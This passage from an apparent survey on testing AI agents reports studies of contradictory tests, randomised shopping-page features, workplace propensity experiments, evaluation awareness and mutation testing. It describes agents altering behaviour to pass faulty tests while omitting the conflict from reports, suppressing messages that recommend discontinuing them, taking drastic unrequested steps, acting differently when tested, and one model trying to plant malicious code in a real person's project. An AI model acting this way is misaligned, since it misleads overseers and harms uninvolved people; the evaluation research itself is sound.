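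A test can also run properly and require wrong behaviour without contradicting the task description. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) examined 349 SWE-bench tasks with one-off mutations and found that 51 of the mutated tests concerned behaviour the bug report never specified. In one, the report was about stacking matrices, but the mutation changed the expected result of a matrix multiplication. An agent that breaks multiplication to pass this test does bad work without disobeying the bug report.

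SpecGuard tries to prove that a task is contradictory before any agent attempts it. A model reads the task description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a small executable specification in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The same model separately translates the tests into Lean. It then connects the specification to the translated tests, and Lean checks whether the specification fails any of them. If it does, any program that follows the specification must fail too.

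One task requires four-digit years, so year 1 becomes "0001", but the mutated test requires "001". SpecGuard's specification pads every year to four digits, so it fails the test, and Lean confirms the contradiction.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, detected 72.8% of the contradictions. GPT-5.6 Sol detected 57.0% and produced the most proofs, for 51.1% of tasks. It wrongly cleared 8.1% of the contradictory tasks, compared with 39.8% when the same model read the tasks and took a majority vote over five judgements. This comparison favours SpecGuard because it returned no verdict on 34.9% of those tasks, while the vote always gave one. The vote detected slightly more contradictions (60.2%) and raised fewer false alarms on unaltered tasks (2.3%, against 6.0%). SpecGuard's main advantages are that it can decline to answer and that other people can check its proofs.

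A proof applies to the original task only if the translation behind it is faithful. Biyani and Dvijotham checked 60 proved cases by hand and judged 52 faithful to the original task. One proof had the right verdict but did not compare the specification with what the test required.

Someone building an impossible task has an advantage over someone checking an unfamiliar repository, because they have both the original and the mutated test. When SpecGuard received both versions, GPT-5.6 Sol's proofs covered 67.0% of tasks. The check costs about half a dollar per task, so it is cheap to run before testing agents. A person still has to review the cases it leaves unresolved and a sample of the proofs.

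### How often agents break the specification

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some of the difference between the benchmarks may come from the tools the agent had. On SWE-bench it had a full set of tools for editing files and running code, while on LiveCodeBench it could only submit answers and read the test results.

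The wording of the prompt had a large effect on LiveCodeBench. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest one, which told it to stop and explain any faulty test. The rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from above 85% to 33%. On SWE-bench, the strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

Giving agents a way to stop helped more there. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Without this option, the harness reported the failed tests after each failed submission and prompted the agent to try again, so an agent that had correctly left the test failing was under pressure to try something else.

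Newer models differ widely. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. The prompt told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but it also told them that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Each model attempted every task under six versions of the prompt, some of which mentioned earlier failures, a threat of shutdown or a human auditor.

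| Model | Runs that broke the rules | Of these, runs whose report clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 (65%) | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 (69%) | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 of 120 (69%) | 70 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 (86%) | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 (100%) | 0 of 120 |

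These rates aren't comparable with GPT-5's 2.9%, which came from a much stricter prompt. Ozer and Nti then told the agents that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, and that they should leave such a test failing and report the conflict. In 280 further runs across the seven models, the agents never broke the rules, and they reported the conflict in 279.

### An ordinary dependency or a reaction to an odd situation

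An impossible task measures how often an agent takes a shortcut when it has no honest way to pass. The agent usually has an honest way in ordinary work, so it may take shortcuts at a very different rate there. GPT-5's 76% therefore doesn't mean that three-quarters of its normal successes were dishonest. A tester has to examine runs on solvable tasks to learn about those successes, as Cursor did.

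One can also argue that the agents were resolving an ambiguity rather than cheating. A contractor told that the client will accept the work when all the tests pass might reasonably follow the tests where they conflict with the specification. The 280 runs without a violation support this view, since every model followed the specification once the prompt gave it priority.

But ambiguity doesn't explain why so many agents kept quiet about the conflict. In 97% of the runs that broke the rules, the agent's reasoning showed it had recognised the contradiction, yet only 30% of the reports explained it clearly. A contractor who sincerely believed the tests came first would have no reason to leave the contradiction out of the report. Kimi K3 broke the specification as often as Qwen3.7-Plus, but it usually told the user, who could then correct the test. A relation for an impossible task should therefore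 cover the final report as well as the test result.

Some evidence suggests that the behaviour also occurs on ordinary tasks. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, detected cheating on its regular software tasks more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness (METR, 2026). That is consistent with the model's 86%, but agreement on one model is little evidence of how well impossible tasks predict ordinary behaviour in general.

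Contradictory tests occur in real projects. Biyani and Dvijotham found 22 in GitHub reports and code changes from the first nine months of 2026, and SpecGuard detected 9 of them. They searched for phrases such as "wrong assertion", so the count doesn't measure how common the problem is. An agent may recognise that a contradiction was planted to test it and behave differently than it would in a real project.

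A tester can make the situation less odd by running the solvable original alongside the impossible version, stating which instruction takes priority, and giving the agent a way to stop and report. If the agent still breaks the specification, it can't be excused by ambiguous instructions or the lack of an honest way out. GPT-5 broke the specification on 9% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where it had a strict prompt and the option to flag the task. That is therefore better evidence of a fault than its 92% rate on LiveCodeBench under a loose prompt.

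## Varying many features at once

A shopping agent sees a product's price, rating, labels and position on the page together. A tester who changes only the price learns its effect at one position and with one set of labels, and the effect may differ elsewhere. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) varied all these features at random in the same experiment, using a mock online store called ACES.

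Each page of the store showed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers generated 500 pages for each of eight kinds of product, such as toothpaste and washing machines. They shuffled the positions, assigned labels at random ("Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or a note that only a few remained), and changed the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. The agent had to choose one product for a typical buyer with no stated preferences.

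Such a task usually has no right answer, so the researchers measured what moved the agent's choices instead of scoring them. Their model gives product j a score uⱼ, which adds up a contribution from each of its features and a constant for the product itself. The chance that the agent picks it is

P(j) = exp(uⱼ) / (exp(u₁) + … + exp(u₈)).

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A feature that adds β to a product's score multiplies the odds of the agent picking that product by exp(β). This multiplier is the odds ratio, the odds with the feature divided by the odds without it. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label had a β of 1.06, an odds ratio of about 2.9. A product that the agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9. The label raises them to about 2.9 to 9, which is a chance of about 24%.

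The table shows how several changes affect a product that starts at 10%. The figures for row and price are calculated from the published coefficients in the same way, with the other seven products held fixed.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | GPT-4.1 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3 | 19.9 | 42.6 |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4 | 20.3 | 16.0 |
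| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4 | 24.0 | 13.6 |
| Price 10% higher | 8.7 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

All three models preferred the top row, but to very different degrees. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a place in the top row offset roughly a doubling of the price, while for Gemini 2.5 Flash it offset a rise of only 17%. The models also preferred different columns. The coefficients imply that if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would pick the top-left one 37% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 would pick it only 11% of the time and would favour the one to its right (27%).

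The same runs test both invariance and sensitivity relations. The agent's choice depended on price and ratings, as it should, but also on position, which shouldn't matter. The "Overall Pick" label is harder to classify, since a store's endorsement may be evidence of quality. An instruction to ignore position barely reduced the position effect. The effect persisted when the agent received a ranked text list instead of a web page, so it didn't come from the way the models read images. These models are now old, and the numbers go out of date quickly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top.

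### Why one change at a time can mislead

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. The folder's name and the prompt's level of detail probably interact, since Microsoft found that a detailed prompt mostly overrode the folder name "poc". The invented figures below show how often an agent adds a login check.

| | Folder "project" | Folder "poc" |
|---|---|---|
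| Detailed prompt | 95% | 94% |
| Vague prompt | 90% | 40% |

Suppose the tester starts with the detailed prompt and the "project" folder. Changing only the folder lowers the rate by 1 point, changing only the prompt lowers it by 5 points, and changing both lowers it by 55 points. A tester who changed only one feature at a time would naturally conclude that neither matters much.

A full factorial design runs every combination of feature values. It works well for a handful of features, but 12 features with two values each have 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, which would take 204,800 runs at 50 runs per combination.

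Random sampling avoids this. Before each run, the tester sets each of the 12 features independently at random, with both values equally likely. In 1,000 runs, about 500 will use the "poc" folder and 500 the "project" folder, and both groups will have roughly the same mix of the other 11 features. The runs also split about evenly on the prompt and each of the other features, so every run provides information about all 12. A regression then estimates the 12 effects together and corrects for any chance imbalance. Changing one feature at a time would instead divide the 1,000 runs among 13 versions (the original and 12 variants), leaving only about 77 runs for each.

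The runs also contain information about pairs of features. Each of the four combinations of folder and prompt will occur in about 250 runs. But the regression will estimate an interaction only if the tester includes a term for it, and covering every pair of the 12 features takes 66 terms. Detecting a 10-point difference in a feature's effect between two settings of another feature also takes about four times as many runs as detecting a 10-point effect.

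### Interactions in a shop

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran over 80,000 trials with 17 models. Their software intercepts a shop's web pages and edits them before the agent reads them. The agent had two similar products open in separate tabs and had to buy one. The researchers added a line such as "This product is a best seller!" to one product, the other or neither. The differences in price and rating came from the shop's own catalogue.

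A higher rating raised a product's chance of purchase by roughly 30 to 80 percentage points for 14 of the 17 models. The effect of viewing order varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first product it saw by 89 points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the second by 35. Among thirty people who made the same kind of choices, order, rating, price and the added line had effects of only 4 to 10 points, and only the added line's effect was statistically significant.

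Price seemed to matter much more when the ratings were equal. For OpenAI's o3, being cheaper raised a product's chance of being chosen by 15 percentage points when the ratings could differ and by 83 when they couldn't. Some of this apparent interaction may come from other differences between the products, because the researchers had to pick new pairs to get equal ratings. They then kept those pairs and made the prices equal too, which is a cleaner comparison, and the effect of the added line on o3 rose from 19 points to 48.

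Whether this counts as an interaction depends on the scale. Suppose a label has an odds ratio of 9. If two products are evenly matched, adding the label to one raises its chance of being chosen from 50% to 90%, a gain of 40 points. If a low price already gives that product a 95% chance, the same label raises it to 99.4%, a gain of about 4 points. Price and label interact strongly in percentage points but not on the odds scale, so a report of an interaction should state which scale it uses.

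Some interactions appear on either scale. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 agents built on six models choose groceries from six pairs of products. One version of the store preselected one product in each pair, and another labelled one product as having the highest customer satisfaction. Half the agents ran with reasoning turned off and half with high reasoning effort.

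Agents kept the preselected product 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% of the time with high reasoning effort, but reasoning raised the rate at which they chose the product with a satisfaction label from 96% to 98%. In odds, the first rate roughly halved and the second roughly doubled. In a plain store with neither cue, the rate was about 50% with or without reasoning, so a tester who varied reasoning effort only there would have found no effect. A satisfaction label is relevant information that an agent has good reason to use when it thinks harder, so the result doesn't simply show that reasoning makes agents more or less gullible.

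The prompt can also change what an agent responds to. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, those recommendations lost nearly all their effect. When the prompt mentioned a tight budget, price dominated the agents' choices. A test of labels or prices should therefore also vary the user's stated preferences, or at least report them.

### Twelve features of a workplace

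The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used random sampling on a much larger scale to study what it calls unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions a model takes by itself that violate norms or people's intentions. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, collected 628,653 runs from 23 models in 11 simulated environments. In one, an assistant that picks out important Slack messages for a chief executive can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, a user asks for an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the model can fail to send it.

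The researchers varied 12 factors. They called six of them strategic because these affect whether unsanctioned behaviour would benefit a model that was pursuing its own goals. The other six do not affect this.

| Group | Factor | What the researchers varied | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Goal instruction | Whether the system prompt gives the model a goal | 2 |
| Strategic | Goal conflict | Whether people's goals clash with the model's | 2 |
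| Strategic | Threat | Replacement, another threat or none | 3 |
| Strategic | Oversight | Whether a person will review the model's actions | 2 |
| Strategic | Efficacy | Whether the behaviour would achieve its purpose | 2 |
| Strategic | Reasoning privacy | Who can supposedly read the model's reasoning | 8 |
| Non-strategic | Anti-misalignment instruction | From encouraging creativity to forbidding misaligned actions | 5 |
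| Non-strategic | Independence instruction | From acting alone to consulting people | 5 |
| Non-strategic | Reasoning instruction | How the model should think about the task | 6 |
| Non-strategic | Filler | How much irrelevant material surrounds the task | 2 |
| Non-strategic | Date | When the scenario takes place | 8 |
| Non-strategic | Reasoning tag | The name of the tag around the model's reasoning | 8 |

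Because several factors have more than two values, there are about 7.4 million combinations, not 4,096. On average, the researchers ran each model about 2,500 times in each environment, so they saw only a tiny fraction of them. They then fitted a logistic regression:

P(unsanctioned) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂))).

Here b sets the base rate for a given model and environment, and cᵢ(Fᵢ) is how much the value of factor i adds to the log-odds. Changing a factor from one value to another therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed number.

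The effect of a 2:1 odds ratio on a rate depends on the starting rate. For rare behaviour, doubling the odds nearly doubles the rate. At a rate of 5%, the odds are 1 to 19, and doubling them gives 2 to 19, a rate of 2/21 or about 9.5%. At 50%, the odds are 1 to 1, and doubling them gives 2 to 1, a rate of about 67%.

Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%, though both are four percentage points. The odds ratios are about 5.2 and 1.2, respectively. But anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent also needs the base rate, since doubling the odds of something that happens once in a million runs may not matter.

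### What moved behaviour

To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers measured how much each improved the regression's fit over one with no factors. Let A′ be the improvement (in log-likelihood) from the strategic factors alone, B′ the improvement from the non-strategic factors alone, and C′ the improvement from all 12. The strategic share is

(A′ − B′ + C′) / (2C′).

This is the average of what the strategic factors explain alone (A′) and what they add to the non-strategic ones (C′ − B′), divided by the total. If A′ were 60, B′ 50 and C′ 100, the share would be 55%.

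The real share was slightly over half on average and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data, with no clear trend as models became more capable. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges that the near-equal split depends on which factors the researchers chose, so the split doesn't mean much by itself and the individual effects are more informative.

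Goal conflict, goal instructions, instructions against misaligned actions and instructions about independence had among the largest effects. Across groups of models, a goal conflict or a goal instruction multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by roughly 1.5. When either had a clear effect in a model–environment pair, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict, and its effect was especially large for Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

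Much of that sensitivity came from the environment with the chip purchase. The Claude 4.5 models practically always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user to confirm first. This counted as unsanctioned because the decision was urgent, though a careful human assistant might do the same. When the researchers left out four environments where the behaviour could be innocent, the effects of goal conflict and goal instructions shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models. There is therefore good evidence that a goal conflict changes behaviour, but much weaker evidence that it makes capable models act against people.

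Filler is the most clearly incidental feature on the list. In one environment, the researchers added irrelevant emails to double the total from 8 to 16. With more filler, Anthropic's models behaved worse, Meta's behaved better, Google's hardly changed, and OpenAI's gave mixed results. The researchers don't explain the pattern. More material gives a model more chances to overlook something, which could explain why some models behaved worse but not why others improved.

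The date, the reasoning tag and efficacy had little effect. The result for efficacy is some evidence that the models weren't choosing actions mainly for their consequences. However, the cues about efficacy were often subtle, while a goal conflict could take up several paragraphs.

### Circular analysis

The researchers typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in their first versions of the environments, so they kept changing the environments until it appeared. This creates a risk of circular analysis, in which a tester selects a scenario because it shows an effect and then uses the same scenario to measure the effect.

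Removing a feature from a scenario can overstate that feature's general effect if the scenario was chosen because it produced misbehaviour with the feature present. Suppose a tester writes a scenario in which a company plans to replace an AI, and keeps rewriting it until the model misbehaves. If the tester then deletes the threat of replacement and the misbehaviour drops, that doesn't show that models generally misbehave to protect themselves. Even if threats made no difference on average, some wordings would provoke the model more with a threat than without one, and the tester's search would tend to find them.

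Repeating the runs corrects for luck in the original results, but the chosen wording may really provoke the model more when the threat is present. It would still be a mistake to generalise from that wording to threats as a whole.

To reduce the risk, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each rewrite on random combinations of the factors and on randomly chosen models, and looked for changes that raised the average rate. A rewrite that worked only with a threat would have been less likely to be kept. They also registered their main questions and analysis in advance. This did not fully remove the risk, because the random draws were uneven: 75% of runs had a goal conflict, and in 85% the behaviour would have achieved its purpose. Rewrites that suited those conditions were more likely to be kept. The researchers think the resulting bias is small, which is plausible, but they could have checked this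 with a few environments that nobody had tuned.

The researchers built the 11 environments to provoke bad behaviour, though GPT-5 showed none in 10 of them. The rates are therefore little evidence of how often agents behave badly in ordinary use, and the odds ratios may not apply there either.

### What an additive model leaves out

The regression adds up the 12 contributions, so it assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount regardless of the other factors' values. In the invented folder example, it would estimate a single effect for "poc", which would be too large for the detailed prompt and too small for the vague one.

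The researchers checked how well the additive model fitted a few combinations of AI model and environment. They ran the same settings 30 times each to estimate how much of the behaviour was predictable from the settings. A regression with the 12 factors and some environment-specific features explained about half of this predictable part on average, and the 12 factors alone often explained much less. Interactions may account for some of the rest.

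Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether efficacy mattered more when the model had a goal, when nobody was reviewing its actions, or under particular reasoning instructions. They found no significant interactions and tested no others, partly because they expected many to average out across models and environments. That is a reasonable way to save effort when the question is about models in general, but less so for a company that deploys one agent in one setting, because effects that cancel out in an average can still be large in each case. Such a company would do better to choose a few plausible interactions in advance and collect enough runs to estimate them.

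### Telling a model that it is being tested

An agent's behaviour may also depend on signs that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is in a test. An agent should usually behave the same way in and out of tests, so these signs are incidental, but they are hard to study because almost every test contains some.

The simplest experiment tests the effect of adding one sentence to the prompt. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Five forecasts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, could each be low or high. That gives only 32 combinations, so Chupilkin ran all of them ten times per model, with and without the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

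The sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's rating fell. It also changed which forecasts mattered most. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 with it. The models in general put less weight on the chance of success, rather than more on civilians. After an adjustment for the narrower range of answers, the effect of a high chance of success fell from 1.14 to 0.79 standard deviations, while the effect of civilian victims hardly changed. A regression that treated the sentence as one more additive factor would have shown the lower ratings but not the change in priorities.

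An agent that reads Chupilkin's sentence learns both that it is being tested and what the test is about. *HarvestBench* (2026) separated the two in a game where agents can pay to avoid killing animals. When the briefing said only that this was an evaluation and that someone was recording the agent's actions, the share of animals killed by Anthropic's Sonnet fell from 19% to 10%. When the briefing said that the treatment of animals counted towards the score, the share fell below 1% for both models tested. The second briefing changes the task, since an agent should respond to a stated scoring rule, so only the first is a fair test of whether the agent behaves better because it is being evaluated.

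*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) kept the prompt identical and varied a short note before it. One note said that the service logs responses to improve quality, while another announced a scored safety evaluation. Comparing the two shows whether models react to testing or merely to monitoring. Compared with a note about ordinary deployment, announcing an evaluation changed behaviour about three and a half times as much on harmful prompts as on benign ones.

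Telling a model that its situation is real doesn't reliably convince it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) combined different system prompts with different writing styles. Even when the system prompt said they were talking to real users, models often still judged that they were in an evaluation, because the style of the text could outweigh the statement. To make a setting seem less like a test, a tester therefore has to change the setting itself, such as the style of its text.

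### Realistic and artificial versions of one task

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, took tasks from records of the Institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and reran them in a simulation. Another model played the user and produced the results of each tool call. Because the real and simulated versions had the same tasks, a model that could tell them apart must have done so from differences in the environment.

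The researchers showed models one record of each kind and asked which came from an evaluation. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models did better when the simulated record came from a task designed to offer a chance to sabotage safety research. They often cited the high stakes, which suggests that the task itself revealed the test, a problem that better tools and file listings can't fix.

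Testers have to compare a model's behaviour in more and less realistic versions of a test to learn whether it depends on spotting the test, since a model may spot one without behaving differently. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had one model simulate a scenario while a copy of the model under test criticised anything that looked artificial. They measured how often the tested model ranked the simulation as more realistic than a record of real use. That share rose from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5, still far from the 50% that would make the two indistinguishable.

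In the more realistic versions, judges saw more concerning behaviour from Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and less from GPT-5.5. These versions also changed the requests and events, so the results don't establish that the first three models had been behaving well for the test. In the original scenarios, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, after it found evidence of wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and had nobody to turn to. The realistic versions never set up that situation. They also replaced openly harmful requests with subtler ones, which Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to accept. To isolate the effect of realism, a tester would have to keep the requests and events the same and change only the surroundings, as Souly and colleagues did with their staff's tasks.

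### When a perturbation looks like a test

A change made for another purpose can also make an agent suspect that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues searched the runs in *Propensity Inference* for comments about being in a test or an artificial scenario. Opus 4.5 made such comments in 30% of about 6,800 runs, though in most of these it only considered the possibility. They then used the same kind of regression to see which factors made the Claude 4.5 models more suspicious. Goal conflicts and threats raised the odds of such comments by a factor of up to about two. Oversight and efficacy had little influence on unsanctioned behaviour, but they affected suspicion about as much as goal conflicts and threats did.

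Adding a goal conflict therefore changes both the model's incentives and how much the scene resembles a test. If the model is more careful when it suspects a test, the measured effect of the conflict will be too small. If it decides that nothing in a simulation can do harm, the measured effect will be too large. The data in *Propensity Inference* were too weak to show how suspicion of a test affected behaviour.

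Souly and colleagues found a similar problem with a threat of replacement. The threat generally made a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 more suspicious, but removing it did not change how often models refused the research tasks overall. The threat may not have affected refusals at all, or its direct effect and the effect of suspicion may have cancelled each other out.

Varying realism and the feature of interest independently lets researchers estimate whether the feature's effect differs between more and less realistic settings. This is better than discarding every run in which the model mentions a test, because the perturbation causes some of those comments, and discarding those runs makes the remaining runs with and without the perturbation no longer comparable. Reporting how often the model voices suspicion in each version also helps, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning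 it.

A model's behaviour may not depend on what it writes about its situation. In July 2026, during one of the Institute's hacking evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a software project run by a real, uninvolved person. The model had described the people it was targeting as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether evidence to the contrary would have stopped it. They added up to 16 random pieces of evidence that the person and the internet connection were real to the model's summary of its work so far, then let it continue in a harmless simulation.

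With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said when asked directly that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the investigators also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Its belief that the target was simulated therefore looks more like an excuse for the attack than its cause. The test can't fully settle this, because the follow-up really was a simulation and the model may have suspected this while it worked. The investigators left GPT-6 Astra out of this part for that reason.

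Suspecting a test can also restrain a model. The newer Opus 5.5 didn't attack, but the investigators think this may be partly because it more often recognised that it might be in an alignment test. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says the setting is simulated, because some models say the same in real use.

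## Checking the tests with deliberately faulty agents

When a perturbation test finds no difference, the agent may not depend on the feature, or the test may be too weak to detect the dependence. A tester can find out what the test can detect by planting a known fault in a copy of the agent and running the test on the copy, as mutation testing does with programs.

Mutation testing damages the agent to learn about the tests, whereas a perturbation test changes the environment to learn about the agent. If the damage makes no difference to the test results, that counts against the tests. (*ImpossibleBench* mutated unit tests, but to learn about agents.) Suppose a booking agent passes all of a company's tests, and an engineer then deletes the instruction to get the user's confirmation before paying. If the damaged agent also passes, the tests would also have missed the accidental loss of that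 instruction.

Engineers write much of what shapes an agent's behaviour, so the easiest way to make a faulty version, or mutant, is to edit its instructions, its tools, its permissions or the way it hands a conversation to another agent. Tools and permissions are also part of the environment, so changing them can test either the agent or the tests themselves. An engineer might rename a tool to see whether the agent copes, which is a perturbation test, or remove one to see whether the tests detect the fault, which is a mutation test. The mutation score is the number of mutants the tests detect divided by the number of valid mutants, which excludes any that don't run or that behave exactly like the original.

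### An airline service with 35 faults

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, illustrate the method with a sample airline customer-service program from OpenAI's toolkit for building agents. A triage agent receives each request and hands it to either an FAQ agent, which can look up answers, or a booking agent, which can change a passenger's seat. Both can hand the conversation back. Each of the two tools is off limits to the two agents that don't need it, which makes four prohibitions.

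A full set of tests for this service has 13 requests. Three are meant to reach each agent, two to use each permitted tool, four to trigger each hand-off, and four to get an agent to use a forbidden tool.

The study uses 14 mutation operators, each a rule for making one kind of change. Applying them everywhere they fit produces 35 mutants of the airline service.

| Part of the service | Changes | Mutants |
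|---|---|---|
| Hand-offs | Remove, redirect, reverse or add one | 11 |
| Tools | Remove or redirect an agent's access, rename a tool, or make it fail | 10 |
| Restrictions | Permit a forbidden tool, forbid a permitted one, or delete a prohibition | 10 |
| Agents | Remove an agent, swap two agents' instructions, or clear one agent's | 4 |

Kahani and Bagherzadeh use three criteria for detecting a mutant. One is coordination, which is met if the agents use different tools, make different hand-offs or run into different prohibitions than in the original. For example, if the triage agent can no longer hand over to the FAQ agent, a routine question no longer leads to a lookup.

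Under the outcome criterion, the tests detect a mutant if the service fails or refuses where it used to succeed, or takes its steps in a different order. If a lookup tool returns errors, the tests can miss the fault under the first criterion because the FAQ agent still calls the tool. They detect it under the outcome criterion if the agent then can't answer.

Under the safety criterion, a test detects a mutant only if an agent succeeds in making a call that the original forbids. If a mutant lets the FAQ agent change seats, the agent's answers to ordinary questions may still look normal. The agent used the new permission only some of the time when it wasn't asked to, so the reliable way to find the fault is to ask it to change a seat.

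### What the suites missed

The full study covered ten workflows with 49 agents, all running on GPT-4.1 mini, now an old model. It used 1,084 mutants and 29,601 runs to compare four test suites. The smoke test covers agents within two hand-offs of the entry point and every tool they may use. The task-success suite covers every agent but at most one tool for each. The random suite is a tenth of all possible tests. The full suite has all 403 possible tests, 248 of which contain a request for a forbidden tool.

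| Suite | Detected by coordination (%) | By outcome (%) | By safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke test | 71.7 | 72.5 | 55.9 |
| Task success | 56.0 | 56.3 | 50.3 |
| Random | 48.8 | 50.6 | 40.1 |
| Full | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The full suite scored perfectly because the researchers counted a mutant as detectable only if at least one of the relevant tests in the full set detected it. By coordination, this definition excluded 101 of the 1,084 mutants. If all 101 were real faults, the full suite would have caught 91% of the mutants and the smoke test 65%. The useful result is the gap between the smaller suites and the full one.

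The researchers assembled the smaller suites from the same 403 tests, so these suites may not resemble the ones companies use. The researchers also compared every tool call and hand-off with the original agent's, which many real suites don't do. A suite that checks only the final answer would probably catch fewer faults.

By outcome, the smaller suites caught only 19% to 28% of deleted prohibitions. This was the worst result for the smoke test and the task-success suite, but the random suite did even worse on failing tools, at 11%. Deleting a prohibition removed a safeguard without opening access, because under the paper's definitions an agent in these workflows still can't call a tool that nobody has permitted (although the paper elsewhere describes the change as adding a capability). Turning a prohibition into a permission is a more serious fault, and the smaller suites caught 49% to 62%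 of those. They caught only 27% to 38% of cases in which an agent had lost its instructions.

At the other extreme, the smoke test caught every renamed tool. The new name probably appeared in the record of tool calls, and that alone counted as a difference. But an agent that works equally well with the new name has passed a perturbation test, so a detected mutant isn't always a worse agent.

### Detecting a mutant when runs vary

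An agent's runs vary, so one run that differs from the original doesn't prove that the tests have detected a mutant. Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each test three times and counted a mutant as detected if at least two of its runs differed from the original's usual record. This majority vote still leaves some false differences, which add up over many tests.

If an unaltered agent follows its usual course in 80% of runs, at least two of three runs will depart from it about 10% of the time. The study's totals imply about nine tests per mutant, and over that many tests an exact copy of the agent would count as a detected mutant 63% of the time. If the agent follows its usual course in 95% of runs, the figure is only 6%. The paper says it reports the rate of these false detections but gives no number. A smaller pilot ranked the suites in the same order, but that agreement may partly reflect false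 detections, since larger suites have more chances of one every time.

A simple remedy is to pass some unaltered copies through the whole procedure as if they were mutants. If a suite flags a share f of these copies and a share s of the mutants, and false detections occur independently of real ones, the share it really detects is

d = (s − f)/(1 − f).

With s = 72% and f = 30%, for example, d is 60%.

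*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines a detection statistically. Of its 12 operators, four change the instructions, three the tools, two the model and three the material in the model's context, for example by cutting it short. Each test has a required success rate. The agent passes if the whole 95% interval for its success rate is at or above the requirement, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive". With a requirement of 85%, 45 successes in 50 runs are inconclusive, but 180 in 200 are just enough to pass.

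Under this scheme, a test detects a mutant if the verdict changes, the success rate changes by a significant and large enough amount, or the distribution of outputs or actions changes significantly. The distribution criterion can reveal a mutant that works differently but succeeds as often as the original agent. The verdict criterion is too loose as written. An agent with 179 successes in 200 runs gets "inconclusive" instead of "pass", so a single unlucky run could count as a detection. Requiring a change from "pass" to "fail" would be safer.

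Several of AgentAssay's operators make changes that a good agent should tolerate, such as replacing an instruction word with a synonym or reordering the tools. If a suite's results stay the same after one of these changes, the agent may simply be robust. It makes more sense to score these changes separately from those that should do damage, such as deleting an instruction.

Bhardwaj reports no mutation scores and leaves experiments with deliberately induced faults for a later version of the paper. The current experiments cover 7,605 runs on five models, and Bhardwaj reports that one method had 86% power to detect changes in behaviour. However, readers can't tell detections from false alarms without knowing which runs contained a fault.

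### Faulty instructions written by a model

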